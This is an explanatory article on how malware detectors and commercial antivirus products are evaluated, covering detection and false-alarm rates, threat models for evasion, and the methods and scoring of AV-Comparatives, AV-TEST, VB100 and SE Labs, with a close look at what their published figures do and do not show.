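# How machine-learning malware detectors are tested, and what public antivirus tests miss about evasion

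## Malware detectors, evasion and the four kinds of test

Malware is software that harms the people whose computers it runs on, for example by stealing their passwords, encrypting their files for ransom or giving a stranger control of the machine. Antivirus products, now often sold as "endpoint security", try to stop it. For a long time they relied mainly on signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts extract from known malware. Signatures work quickly and reliably on familiar files, but a small change to a malicious program can break the match. Vendors have therefore added machine-learning models, which learn how malicious files tend to differ from harmless ones by training on large collections of labelled programs. These models can flag a file that no analyst has examined.

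Malware detectors are hard to evaluate. Testing laboratories regularly publish protection rates close to the maximum, while researchers who let an attacker study a detector and respond to it often report much lower figures. Both can be correct because they measure different things, but loose vocabulary makes the difference easy to miss. The word "detector", for example, covers any system that labels a file or a behaviour as malicious or harmless, from a single model to the entire security product a customer installs.

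### From a file to a score

Most published research concerns static analysis, which means judging a file from its contents without running it. Files differ in length, so the first step is to turn each one into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. Researchers on Windows malware commonly use a recipe called EMBER, which dates from 2018. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that turns every Windows program into a list of 2,568 numbers. Some describe basic properties such as the file's size. Others record how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look (compressed or encrypted content looks very random), which outside functions the program calls, and whether any of 76 telltale strings or patterns appear in it. Others describe the digital signature, including whether the certificate is self-signed, and 88 more record the errors and warnings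 produced when software tries to parse the file, since malicious files are often malformed.

The model combines the features because no single one is enough to tell whether a file is malware. Joyce and colleagues used a common type of model, gradient-boosted decision trees. Their main detection model consists of 500 small trees, built one after another so that each corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the file's features, such as whether a number is above a certain value, and arrives at one of at most 64 end points, each of which adds to or subtracts from a running total. The final total, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, is the score. A high score means that the file resembles the malware in the training data more than it resembles the harmless software. Other models use a neural network that takes the raw bytes instead of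 hand-built features, but they also produce a score.

To turn a model's score into a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model calls a file malicious. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more malware. In a made-up example, a tester runs 1,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless files through one model and tries two thresholds.

| Threshold | Malware flagged | Malware missed | Harmless files flagged | Harmless files passed |
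|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 980 | 20 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.9 | 930 | 70 | 10 | 9,990 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious test cases that the detector flags. It is 98% (980 out of 1,000) at the lower threshold and 93% at the higher one. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless test cases that the detector flags or blocks. It is 1% (100 out of 10,000) at the lower threshold and 0.1% at the higher one. Research papers usually call the detection rate the "true positive rate" or "recall", and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate". Raising the threshold, with no change to the model, prevents 90 false alarms but lets 50 more malicious programs through.

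A detection rate therefore means very little without a false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags every file has a detection rate of 100%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that EMBER's developers quoted their original model's performance at two limits, below 1% and below 0.1% false alarms. The model caught less malware at the stricter limit. The right limit depends on the use. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Such a strict limit is reasonable because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones on an ordinary computer.

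### A model and a product

A static model is one part of the product a customer installs. If someone clicks on a malicious link, a web filter may block the address before any file arrives. If a file does arrive, the product can check it against its signatures and look up its reputation in the vendor's cloud before the static model scores it. If the file still gets to run, behavioural detection assesses which processes it starts, which files it alters and where it connects. Microsoft describes an arrangement of this kind for its Defender Antivirus. Lightweight models on the device classify files within milliseconds. For an unknown threat, the device sends a description of the file, or the file itself, to the cloud, which analyses it with larger models and may run the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment for watching suspicious programs.

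Because a product can stop an attack at many points, testers of whole products tend to measure protection instead of detection. The protection rate is the share of malicious test cases in which the system ends up uncompromised, whichever component stopped the attack. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* counts a system as uncompromised if the malware is not running, or the product has removed or terminated it, and no changes to the system remain. Either rate can be higher than the other, because a product can protect the machine by blocking a web address without judging any file, or detect malware only after the damage is done.

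A result for a model does not carry over to a product that contains it. The product's web filter or runtime detection may still stop a malicious file that the static model misses, so the model's result can make the product look worse than it is. A product's result can also make its model look better than it is, because the web filter may have blocked most of the malware. In *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026), the Polish laboratory AVLab lists separately what each product stopped at the web layer and at runtime, a breakdown that a single protection rate does not show.

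A less obvious problem is that the layers affect one another. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a detector with three stages: signatures, then a static model, then a behavioural model. Running every file in a sandbox is slow, so some versions of their system use two thresholds at the static stage. Files that score below the lower threshold pass as harmless, files that score above the upper one count as malicious, and only those in between go on to behavioural analysis. An attacker who gets a file's score low enough therefore also evades the behavioural model, because the file never reaches it. But a change that fools the static model may match a signature. Ponte and colleagues conclude that testing components in isolation can understate or overstate a system's security. How far commercial products resemble their reconstruction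 is mostly guesswork, since vendors keep the details secret. Microsoft, for one, lists behaviour monitoring that runs on the device itself after a program has started.

### Evasion and the attacker's position

Evasion means changing malware so that it still works but the detector no longer flags it. The requirement that it still works separates this field from the better-known attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker can alter pixels almost at will. An attacker who changes the 2,568 feature values must also have a real program that produces them, loads without error and does its damage. Such programs exist because the Windows file format leaves room for content that affects a program's features but not what it does.

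An adaptive attacker observes how a particular detector responds and changes the attack accordingly. Someone who sends the same file to a million computers without changing it is not adaptive, however skilled the file's author. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of published machine-learning defences that looked sound under weak attacks but failed under stronger ones, and it recommends testing any new defence against adaptive attacks. NIST treats adaptive attacks as a case of full attacker knowledge, whereas *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists adaptivity separately from knowledge. The separate listing suits malware better, because an attacker can adapt while knowing very little about the detector.

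How much an attacker can learn depends on the threat model, the testers' assumptions about what the attacker knows, sees and can change. In the white-box setting, the attacker has a copy and full knowledge of the model, and can work out which changes lower the score most. NIST describes this as a way of testing against the worst case. For malware, this setting could also arise in practice, because vendors place some of their models on customers' machines, and Ponte and colleagues consider it plausible that an attacker could extract one.

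An attacker without a copy of the model may still be able to submit files and read the scores. If a change lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.91, the detector still flags the file, but the attacker learns that the change helped. An attacker who sees only verdicts has a harder task, because most attempts return "malicious" with no sign of whether the change helped. Someone who buys an antivirus product and tries files on it is in roughly this position. NIST counts both as black-box settings and recognises a range of grey-box settings between these and full knowledge of the model. For instance, an attacker may know which features the model uses but not its parameters. An attacker can also avoid querying the target by using a transfer attack, which means preparing a file against a substitute model in the hope that it will also fool the real one.

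The query budget is the number of times the attacker may query the detector before the final attempt. Duddu and colleagues grade it as no access, a single query, a fixed number of queries or unlimited use. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that figure comes from machine learning in general, not antivirus products. Ponte and colleagues allowed their automated attacks at most 500. They ran these attacks against the early stages or a substitute and then tested the resulting files on the complete system, because each query to the complete system would have meant waiting for the behavioural stage to finish. They acknowledge that this may make their system look more robust than it is, since an attacker who queried the complete system would do at least as well. A claim that a detector "resists evasion" is therefore incomplete without a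 threat model and a query budget, just as a detection rate is incomplete without a false-alarm rate.

### Where the figures come from

Independent laboratories, among them AV-Comparatives in Austria, SE Labs in Britain and AV-TEST in Germany, test complete products. They install each one on a machine, expose it to malware collected from the internet or to attacks the laboratory stages, and record whether the machine stayed clean. These tests come closest to a customer's experience. AV-Comparatives cautions that a perfect score means only that the product protected against the samples in that test. *Beyond the Hype* (2020), an evaluation of commercial detectors, argued that the AV-TEST and SE Labs evaluations seemed too easy to reveal differences between products. Ponte and colleagues object that benchmarks of this type report detection rates and false alarms but not resistance to deliberately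 modified programs.

Multi-engine scanners run one file through many vendors' detection engines. The best known is VirusTotal, which checks a submitted file with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services and, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*, displays each engine's label. Because it is easy to count the engines that flag a file, people readily use the count to rank products. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* advises against this, partly because the engines on VirusTotal are command-line versions that can lack the desktop product's behavioural analysis.

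Research benchmarks are public collections of files or features, with fixed rules for training and testing, that anyone can use to compare models. EMBER2024 covers more than 3.2 million files. Models train on the first 52 weeks of collection and are tested on the following 12, so the test files are newer than any the model learned from. The ground truth, meaning the labels treated as correct, comes from the verdicts of antivirus products on VirusTotal, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with the existing industry. Researchers also use benchmarks to study attacks on detectors systematically, because they can query an open model as often as they like. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies could not be compared because they used different data, thresholds and attack settings. *EXE-Bench* trains every model on the same files, sets the threshold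 at a 1% false-alarm rate wherever the model allows it, and measures detection as the attacker changes more and more bytes. However, research benchmarks nearly always test single static models rather than products.

Vendors measure their own products using reports from millions of customers' machines, which outsiders don't have. They often publish just a count of blocked threats. Microsoft, for example, states that Defender Antivirus blocks five billion threats on devices every month. That number grows with the customer base and the volume of attacks, and it doesn't show how many threats got through.

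These sources measure different things, so a gap between two of their figures is easy to misread. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US Navy, compared the laboratories' reports with academic evaluations and found that the academic work "paints a much less rosy picture". The study's own experiment did not test evasion, because nobody altered the files to avoid detection. The researchers delivered each file to a fresh virtual machine with the detector installed, waited about 90 seconds, ran the file and waited again. Most of the malware came from a public collection, and the files included many types besides Windows programs. A low detection rate in such a test may reflect the choice of files, and it is not evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

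Malware collected from the internet complicates this further, because attackers may well have tried it on popular products before releasing it, so the samples may already be adapted to evade them. But once a laboratory has collected the samples, it gives the same files to every product, and nobody revises a file because one product blocked it. Readers of any published figure therefore need to know whether anyone in the test changed the malware based on that detector's responses. Which of the four sources, if any, shows a buyer how well a complete product withstands an attacker who adapts malware in this way?

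## How AV-Comparatives chooses, runs and scores malware samples

AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory that tests complete products, runs two tests with malware that criminals have already released. The Real-World Protection Test begins with a malicious web address. The Malware Protection Test begins with a malicious file that has already reached the computer, for example on a USB stick. A separate Advanced Threat Protection Test uses attacks that the laboratory stages itself. Neither the web test nor the file test involves an adaptive attacker, and what they measure depends heavily on which samples the laboratory picks.

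### From a web address to a verdict

AV-Comparatives usually finds test cases with a crawler, a program that continuously searches the web for malicious sites. It also searches by hand, and on the rare days when the two methods find too few working addresses, outside researchers under contract supply more. Some addresses lead to exploits, which use a flaw in the browser or another program to install malware. The rest link directly to a malicious program, as if the user had followed a link in a spam email or mistaken the file for a game.

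AV-Comparatives leaves most of the malicious addresses it evaluates out of its published test. Its *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026) estimates that the laboratory evaluates several tens of thousands a year, while the test uses 100 a month. The laboratory removes sites it has already tested, copies of the same malware on other domains, "grey" files that are not clearly malicious, and sites that vanish during the test. It also loses many exploits because its machines run a fully updated Windows 11 with up-to-date applications, which no longer have the flaws those exploits need.

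The laboratory sends each surviving address to all the test machines at once. If it tested the products one after another, the later ones would have more time to receive an update, and the site might have disappeared or changed its file. The machines are identical apart from the security product. In the consumer series, the product keeps its default settings. It has unrestricted access to its vendor's cloud, and the laboratory installs the latest signatures before each test case. These conditions are better for the product than those on a customer's computer whose updates are a week behind.

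If nothing blocks the malware, it runs, and the laboratory waits several minutes so that behavioural detection has time to react and undo any damage. Separate monitoring software records changes to files, system settings, running processes and network traffic, so the result doesn't depend on the product's own report. The case counts as blocked if the machine ends up clean and as compromised if the malware has infected it.

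When a product asks the user what to do, the testers always choose "Allow". They count the malware as blocked if the product stops it anyway, and call the case user-dependent if the machine is compromised. A firewall alert that asks whether a malicious program may connect to the internet doesn't count as protection, since the malware is already running.

AV-Comparatives gives half credit for "user-dependent" cases, in which the product leaves the decision to the user. In its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), Sophos blocked 195 of 200 cases, left 2 to the user and let 3 through, for a protection rate of 98.0% (97.5% plus half of 1%). Trellix also scored 98.0%, by blocking 196 and letting 4 through. The half credit is a convention and isn't based on any measurement of how often real users would choose wrongly.

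The false-alarm test has two parts because products divide the work differently between their web filters and file scanners. The testers visit about 1,000 popular domains, and download and install about 100 applications featured on popular download portals. They also include a few clean files that came up in earlier disputes.

### Results from the 2026 web tests

The February–March 2026 round covered 20 consumer products and 200 test cases. AV-Comparatives published the results only as a chart whose scale starts at 70%. Under a rule first used in this round, the laboratory tests slightly more than 100 cases a month, then removes cases that every product detected, starting with the oldest, until 100 remain. The web version, AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), gives the number of cases as 200 in two places and as 212 just above the chart. The larger number may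 be the count before 12 cases were removed, but that is a guess.

The full report for February to May 2026 covers 400 cases. AV-Comparatives' announcement, *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), names seven winners of the top award (Avast, AVG, Bitdefender, Kaspersky, Microsoft, Norton and TotalAV) but gives no rates. Members of the MalwareTips forum quote some of the rates in the thread *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026). Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of cases (396) with no false alarms, and ESET blocked 98.5% (394) with two. Two cases therefore separate a product in the laboratory's top group from one in the group below.

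Business products score about as high. In March and April 2026, their rates ranged from 95.5% for SenseOn to 100% for Bitdefender and Elastic. Across 400 cases from March to June, Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic shared the best rate, 99.8%, according to AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up*. That rate corresponds to one miss for each product.

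AV-Comparatives warns readers not to compare its business and consumer series, because the samples, dates and settings differ. Vendors may configure their own business products for the test. CrowdStrike ran at its maximum level, "Extra Aggressive", and Elastic set its malware threshold to "aggressive". Elastic stopped every sample in both the web test and a separate test with 1,000 malicious files. It also fell in the "high" band for false alarms on non-business software (31 to 65), and no product fell in a worse band. An aggressive threshold would be expected to catch more malware and raise more false alarms, although CrowdStrike and ESET also chose aggressive settings and stayed in the middle band. The laboratory requires each vendor to use one configuration for all of a year's business tests, so vendors can't choose maximum protection for one test and maximum speed for another. But customers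 who keep the default settings may get quite different protection, and some business products ship with all their protection features turned off.

AV-Comparatives says scores look so high because it tries to include as many exploits as possible, and almost all major products handle exploits in circulation well. It adds that a fully patched Windows machine leaves few different exploits to test with.

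AV-Comparatives describes its test less carefully in its publicity than in its warning about perfect scores. In the press release *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026), its founder, Andreas Clementi, calls the test a way to evaluate products "when the unexpected happens". His example is a worm that the laboratory's researchers found inside 3D-model files on Fab.com, Epic Games' marketplace. The worm was unexpected, but the test mostly uses malicious sites that a crawler can find, and it cannot include malware that no laboratory has found.

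### Ten thousand files on a disk

A product can score well on the web test even if one of its layers of protection is weak, as the laboratory acknowledges in the introduction to its full February–May report. The introduction, which the forum user harlan4096 reproduces in *AV-Comparatives* (2026), adds that a web filter doesn't help when malware arrives on a USB stick or over the local network. The Malware Protection Test covers these other routes.

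For the March 2026 round, AV-Comparatives assembled 10,000 samples (*Malware Protection Test*, 2026). It used telemetry, the data that security software sends back from users' machines, to favour recent, widespread malware. It also grouped similar variants so that one piece of malware with many versions would not dominate the set. Collection stopped at the beginning of February and testing began at the beginning of March, with every product fully updated, so vendors had about a month to find even the newest samples and add detection for them. As in the web test, the laboratory started with a slightly larger set and removed surplus samples that every product had detected, starting with the oldest.

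Each product first scans the files without running them, both as the system accesses them and when the tester requests a scan. The laboratory runs these scans once offline and once online. It then runs any file that no scan detected, with the internet connected, so that behavioural detection can act. If the product fails to prevent or reverse every change within a set time, the laboratory records a miss. The table gives the three resulting rates for six of the 20 products.

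| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Protection rate | Cases compromised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 2 | 19 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 99.97% | 3 | 14 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 7 | 3 |
| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% | 99.50% | 50 | 16 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 83 | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 91 | 8 |
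| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 21 | 14 |

The offline rates range from 56.1% to 98.6%, but the protection rates range only from 99.09% to 99.98%. So the products reach similar results in very different ways, which the protection rate alone does not show.

Panda is the extreme case. Its offline scans missed about 4,390 of the 10,000 files. With access to the cloud it missed about 1,180. When the laboratory ran the remaining files, Panda stopped roughly 1,100 of them and 83 compromised the machine. In other words, its last layer caught about 93% of what reached it. Trend Micro detected more files in the online scans than Panda did, but it stopped only about 86% of the remainder at runtime and finished with the lowest protection rate of all. (These shares are approximate, partly because some products detect a few files offline that they miss online.)

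Panda's 99.17% applies only to a computer that can reach Panda's cloud. The 56.1% may understate Panda's protection offline, because the laboratory never ran the files without a connection, and behaviour monitoring on the device might have stopped some of them. AV-Comparatives suggests that vendors of cloud-dependent products warn users when the connection drops, and notes that a product's cloud service can be unreachable even when the computer is online. Products can also raise more false alarms offline, because they cannot check a suspicious file against the vendor's online list of harmless ones.

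AV-Comparatives claims that keeping part of the protection in the cloud stops malware authors from adapting quickly to new detection rules. This is plausible for an attacker who reverse-engineers a copy of the product, because some of the rules aren't in the copy. It is less convincing for an attacker who installs the product, stays online and tries one modified file after another, because the cloud still returns a verdict each time. The test provides no evidence for or against the claim, because its 10,000 files never change.

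### How clusters and false alarms become awards

AV-Comparatives bases its awards on more than protection rates. It first groups the products with the help of hierarchical clustering, a statistical method that repeatedly joins the closest results. The testers can depart from the outcome where it would make no sense. For example, if every product did badly, the best would not automatically receive the top award. In the web test, the laboratory treats all products in a cluster as equally effective if their false alarms are below the industry average, though whether the gaps between clusters are significant depends on the number of test cases.

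The second ingredient is the number of false alarms. The March report combines the two as follows.

| False alarms | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | ADVANCED+ | ADVANCED | STANDARD | TESTED |
| 11–20 | ADVANCED | STANDARD | TESTED | TESTED |
| 21–40 | STANDARD | TESTED | TESTED | TESTED |
| Over 40 | TESTED | TESTED | TESTED | TESTED |

Fourteen of the 20 products were in cluster 1, with protection rates of 99.91% or more. Cluster 2 was empty, cluster 3 had four products, and cluster 4 had two, Panda and Trend Micro. After adjusting for false alarms, AV-Comparatives rated ten products ADVANCED+, four ADVANCED and six TESTED.

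F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection rate in the test, with two compromised cases each, but missed the top award, ADVANCED+, because of their 19 false alarms. VIPRE and Total Defense let nine samples through but received it because they raised only four false alarms. This is a reasonable way to penalise a product that flags too much, but a single false alarm can change the award. Fortect received ADVANCED+ with ten, and an eleventh would have moved it down a level. The same award can also cover quite different weaknesses. Trend Micro, with eight false alarms and the lowest protection rate, received the same award as Malwarebytes, which let fewer than half as many samples through but raised 23 false alarms. A reader who cares more about one kind of error than the other has to check the raw figures.

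### Twenty products, about thirteen engines

Many of the 20 tested products share an engine, the component that scans files, so their results are not 20 separate measurements. According to a footnote in the March report, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's engine. F-Secure, Fortect and TotalAV use one from Avira, which was not itself in the test, and AVG and Norton use Avast's. Including Bitdefender and Avast, ten products use these three engines. The footnote lists no outside engine for the other ten, so the 20 products use about 13 engines in total.

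Some products that share an engine have identical results. Avast, AVG and Norton have the same figures in every column, including nine false alarms each. F-Secure and TotalAV are also identical, as are Total Defense and VIPRE. But products with the same engine can still perform differently. Fortect's scan results match F-Secure's, but it let five samples through instead of two and raised 10 false alarms instead of 19, presumably because the vendors add different layers or choose different settings.

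All ten products with a shared engine were in cluster 1, which raises the averages. If each of the 13 families counts once, the average offline detection rate falls from 91.2% to 87.8%, and the average protection rate falls from 99.79% to 99.71%. The ten winners of ADVANCED+ represent only five engine families (Avast, Avira, Bitdefender, Kaspersky and Microsoft), so their results are closer to five independent successes than ten. An attacker who gets a file past Bitdefender's engine may have got past one layer of four products in this test.

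### The missing population

Neither test uses a sample drawn in a known way from a defined population of attacks, so Panda's protection rate of 99.17% does not estimate the share of all attacks that it stops.

AV-Comparatives' result doesn't measure what share of the attacks reaching users' computers in a given month would be stopped. A file that arrives on a million machines accounts for a million of those attacks, but AV-Comparatives counts each sample once and thins out the variants, even though it favours widespread malware. The result also doesn't measure the detection rate for all distinct malicious files in circulation, because choosing prevalent files leaves out most of the many rare ones. Rare files are probably harder to detect, because vendors are less likely to have seen them. A rate for all distinct files would therefore probably be lower, but we can't work out from the test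 how much lower.

Removing surplus samples also makes the test set depend on which products took part. A file that only Panda misses stays in the set, but if Panda had not taken part, every product would have detected the file and the laboratory could have removed it. Microsoft's percentage therefore depends slightly on which other products were tested.

The protection rate also depends on how many easy samples the laboratory leaves in. In the March test, the 20 products recorded 415 misses between them, so at most 415 of the 10,000 files got past any product, and at least 9,585 were stopped by all 20. If the laboratory had removed the files that every product stopped, Panda's 83 misses would have been out of at most 415 files, and its protection rate would have been 80% or lower. If the laboratory had instead added another 10,000 files that every product stopped, Panda's rate would have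 been about 99.6%. Neither change would have affected the ranking, because each product's number of misses would have stayed the same.

The rates are therefore more useful for comparing products within one round than for estimating the probability that a product will stop the next attack. They are also a poor way to compare results from different tests. Microsoft and ESET each missed 7 of the 10,000 files in March, or 0.07%. In the February–May web test, they missed 1% and 1.5%, about 14 and 21 times as much. Fresher malware may account for part of the gap, but the two tests also differ in how the malware arrives and how the laboratory selects it. AV-Comparatives recommends against choosing a product based on a single test, or even a single type of test.

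### AV-TEST and VB100

AV-TEST's procedure resembles a combination of the two AV-Comparatives tests. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that AV-TEST exposed 14 consumer products to more than 12,000 samples in March and April 2026. Some samples were brand new, and most came from a reference set of recently detected malware. Eight products detected everything. AV-TEST converts the detection rates into a score of up to 6 points, which hides small differences. Avira detected 99.7% in one month of the real-world part and received the same 6 points as the eight perfect products. *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (AV-TEST, 2026) lists 15 business products for January and February, and 13 of them scored 6 points for protection while the other two scored 5.5. The real-world part of the consumer test exposed each product to new malware 500 times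 over two months. AV-Comparatives used 200 web cases over a similar period, although it still claims in its methodology to use far more cases per month than any similar test. Virus Bulletin's VB100 certification is much narrower. It tests whether a product's static detection layer recognises common malicious Windows files without too many false alarms, and it never runs the files. A detection rate of at least 99.5% earns an A+, but the lowest passing grade, D, requires only 75%. A product can therefore be VB100-certified while its scanner misses a quarter of common malware, and the certificate does not cover its web filter or behavioural detection.

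## How SE Labs turns attacks into an accuracy rating

SE Labs, a British laboratory, uses two kinds of attack in one test. Most are malware that criminals are spreading at the time, as in the AV-Comparatives tests, and SE Labs stages the rest itself. It gives each product points for how it handles the attacks and how it treats harmless software, then publishes the sum as a "Total Accuracy Rating". In the home test of April to June 2026, one product let 10 of 25 staged attacks through and still received a rating of 91% and an AA award, one level below the top.

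### One hundred attacks and 100 harmless items

SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) covers 11 consumer products. SE Labs tested each one with 75 "general" attacks taken live from the internet, 25 "targeted" attacks that it staged itself, and 100 legitimate programs and websites. A separate report covers enterprise products.

SE Labs' *Endpoint Protection Testing Methodology* (2019), which the 2026 reports still cite, sets out the rules for the general attacks. The staff first try each threat on an unprotected machine to confirm that it works. They then expose the protected machines to it the way a victim would encounter it, so a malicious attachment arrives by email and a malicious download comes from its website. Web traffic passes through a system that can replay a session, so every product faces the same threat even if the site behaves unpredictably. If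 malware runs, it has 10 minutes to do something harmful. If a threat stops working during the test, for example because the criminals' server goes offline, SE Labs removes it from every product's results.

Like AV-Comparatives, SE Labs gives the products full internet access and the latest updates. But its methodology calls for test machines to have popular applications with known weaknesses, so exploits that would fail on AV-Comparatives' fully updated machines may work on SE Labs' machines.

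A targeted attack also begins with something like a phishing email or an infected website, but then a tester takes over and acts as an intruder would. The tester tries to explore the machine, copy a document from the desktop and gain the highest privileges, then use those privileges to steal passwords or record keystrokes. SE Labs follows the whole chain because a web filter has no chance to act if the test starts by running the malware, and behavioural detection has too little activity to analyse if the test stops before any damage.

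### Public tools, and the same attacks for everyone

SE Labs builds its targeted attacks with free, publicly available hacking tools. "[W]e do not write unique malware", the laboratory explains, so there is no technical reason for any vendor to do badly. In *Q1 2021 Endpoint Protection Test Plan*, Edwards and Dumitrascu (2021) reported that the laboratory used a well-known public framework with its default settings and chose exploits partly on the basis of a 2016 report on data breaches. The 2026 reports don't name the tools, and the practice may have changed since 2021.

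This rules out malware written from scratch for one victim, which no vendor has seen before. Vendors can download the same public tools as SE Labs, study the files those tools produce and add detection for them. The published method doesn't include an adaptive attacker either, since every product faces the same attacks.

SE Labs' publicity makes its test sound harder than the published method indicates. In a press release about the late-2025 round, the company describes "purpose-built, evasive attacks", and its founder, Simon Edwards, speaks of adversaries that are "persistent, adaptive, and motivated". "Persistent" is accurate, because the tester keeps trying further steps after getting in. The attacks may also be evasive, since public tools can disguise the files they create. But the published method does not support the word "adaptive".

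Edwards has a reasonable defence for testing with known techniques. In his introduction to the 2026 report, he writes that attackers still don't need novel malware to break into an organisation, and that they increasingly combine familiar tools with legitimate system functions. A product that fails against public tools therefore has a serious weakness. Passing is useful evidence that a product can handle known techniques, but little evidence that it can handle new ones.

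### Four points for a block

The protection score is a sum of points over the 100 attacks.

| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| The product detects the threat | +1 |
| It blocks the threat before any malicious activity starts | +2 |
| It neutralises a threat that is already running | +1 |
| It removes all significant traces | +1 |
| It keeps blocking a persistent threat but doesn't remove it | −2 |
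| The threat compromises the machine | up to −5 |

The maximum is 400 points for 100 blocked attacks, which implies four points per block. Detecting and blocking account for three of them. The fourth is presumably for removing all traces, although the report defines that point as applying only to threats that the product neutralised after they started. The enterprise report supports this reading, because Trellix lost a point there for a trace left by a web attack it had blocked. A product would then earn three points for detecting, stopping and fully cleaning up a threat that had run for a while.

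SE Labs deducts five points from a product when a general attack succeeds. For a targeted attack, the deduction grows as the tester gets further. The product loses one point if any command reveals information about the machine, one if the tester steals a document, two if the tester gains system-level privileges, and one if the tester then uses them successfully. A product that detects the attack without stopping it gets one point back, because the user at least receives a warning.

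Avast and Sophos each blocked 98 attacks and let two targeted ones through, but they received different scores. Avast detected neither of the two, lost the full ten points and finished with 382. Sophos detected both and finished with 388. Detection accounts for two of the six points between them, and Sophos presumably kept the other four because the intruder got less far on the machine it protected.

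SE Labs found that the product failed to detect the intruder's first access in half of the successful targeted attacks. Those attacks then often ran unhindered to the final stage.

### Twenty points for a false alarm

A product earns two points for allowing a harmless program without bothering the user. It earns less if it asks the user what to do, and can score as low as minus two if it blocks the program as malicious. SE Labs multiplies the result by a weight from 1 to 5 for the program's popularity, on the grounds that blocking Microsoft Word does far more harm than blocking an obscure old toolbar.

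A product that blocks a program in the most popular class therefore gets minus ten points instead of ten, a loss of 20. A product that fails to detect an attack that completely compromises the machine gets minus five instead of four, a loss of nine. One false alarm on a very popular program thus loses more points than two complete compromises, a weighting that may not match the priorities of a home user whose files have been encrypted for ransom.

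SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2025), which covers September 2025, gives a maximum of 680 points for harmless items, but its printed weights would give 640. It lists 40 items of high impact (weight 4), 40 of medium impact (3) and 20 of low impact (2). Weights of 5, 3 and 1 would give 680 and also fit the deductions. Webroot lost 20 points for one blocked item, TotalAV lost 40 for two, and Malwarebytes lost 52 for three (20, 20 and 12). A loss of 20 on a single item is possible only with a weight of 5, so the printed list is probably a leftover or a mistake. The ratings are consistent with the 680-point maximum, but recalculating them from the printed weights will give the wrong answer.

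### How Webroot reached 91%

The table shows all 11 home products.

| Product | General attacks stopped (of 75) | Targeted attacks stopped (of 25) | Protection points (of 400) | Legitimacy points (of 680) | Total rating | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 75 | 25 | 400 | 680 | 100% | AAA |
| McAfee | 75 | 24 | 391 | 680 | 99% | AAA |
| Sophos | 75 | 23 | 388 | 680 | 99% | AAA |
| Norton | 75 | 23 | 387 | 680 | 99% | AAA |
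| Avast | 75 | 23 | 382 | 680 | 98% | AAA |
| Microsoft | 75 | 22 | 379 | 680 | 98% | AAA |
| Panda | 74 | 22 | 374 | 680 | 98% | AAA |
| Scanguard | 71 | 23 | 345 | 680 | 95% | AAA |
| Malwarebytes | 74 | 25 | 391 | 628 | 94% | AA |
| TotalAV | 70 | 24 | 345 | 640 | 91% | AA |
| Webroot | 75 | 15 | 323 | 660 | 91% | AA |

These counts come from the report's tables, and the report's text understates some of them. According to the text, four products missed one or two general attacks each, but the tables show four misses for Scanguard and five for TotalAV. The text also says that every product except Webroot missed at most two targeted attacks, but the tables show three misses each for Microsoft and Panda.

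Across the 11 products, targeted attacks succeeded in 26 of 275 attempts (about 9%), while general attacks succeeded in only 11 of 825 (about 1%). Ten of the 26 successful targeted attacks were against Webroot.

Webroot stopped all 75 general attacks but only 15 of the 25 targeted ones. It blocked 88 attacks outright and neutralised two. Full marks for those 90 would have given it 358 points, but it finished with 323, so it lost about 35 points for the ten compromises, or 3.5 each. The average penalty was below the maximum of five because Webroot detected at least four of the ten and perhaps also because some of the intrusions didn't reach the last stage. The 323 points are 81% of the maximum, a figure that SE Labs publishes separately as the "Protection Accuracy Rating". Webroot also scored 660 of 680 points for harmless items, which brought its total to 983 of 1,080 points, or 91%.

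Leaving harmless software alone accounts for 63% of the available points, and eight of the 11 products earned all of them. Stopping general attacks accounts for another 28%, and most products did very well on that too. Stopping targeted attacks accounts for only 9%, although the products differed most on this part of the test. A product therefore has to do very badly against targeted attacks before its total falls much.

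Webroot and TotalAV have the same headline figure, 91%, for nearly opposite reasons. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Factsheet Total AV Premium* (2026) lists 70 general and 24 targeted attacks stopped. SE Labs considers the typical home user more vulnerable to widespread threats from the web, so Webroot's record may be better for that user. It is clearly worse for someone who has reason to fear a determined intruder.

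The award can be just as misleading. Scanguard and TotalAV appear to be closely related, since the report lists the same application version for both and, at the end of the test, the same virus definitions. They also have the same protection score, but TotalAV lost 40 points for two false alarms and received AA, while Scanguard received AAA. Malwarebytes stopped 99 of 100 attacks, including every targeted one, but its three false alarms left it with a lower award than Scanguard, which let six attacks through.

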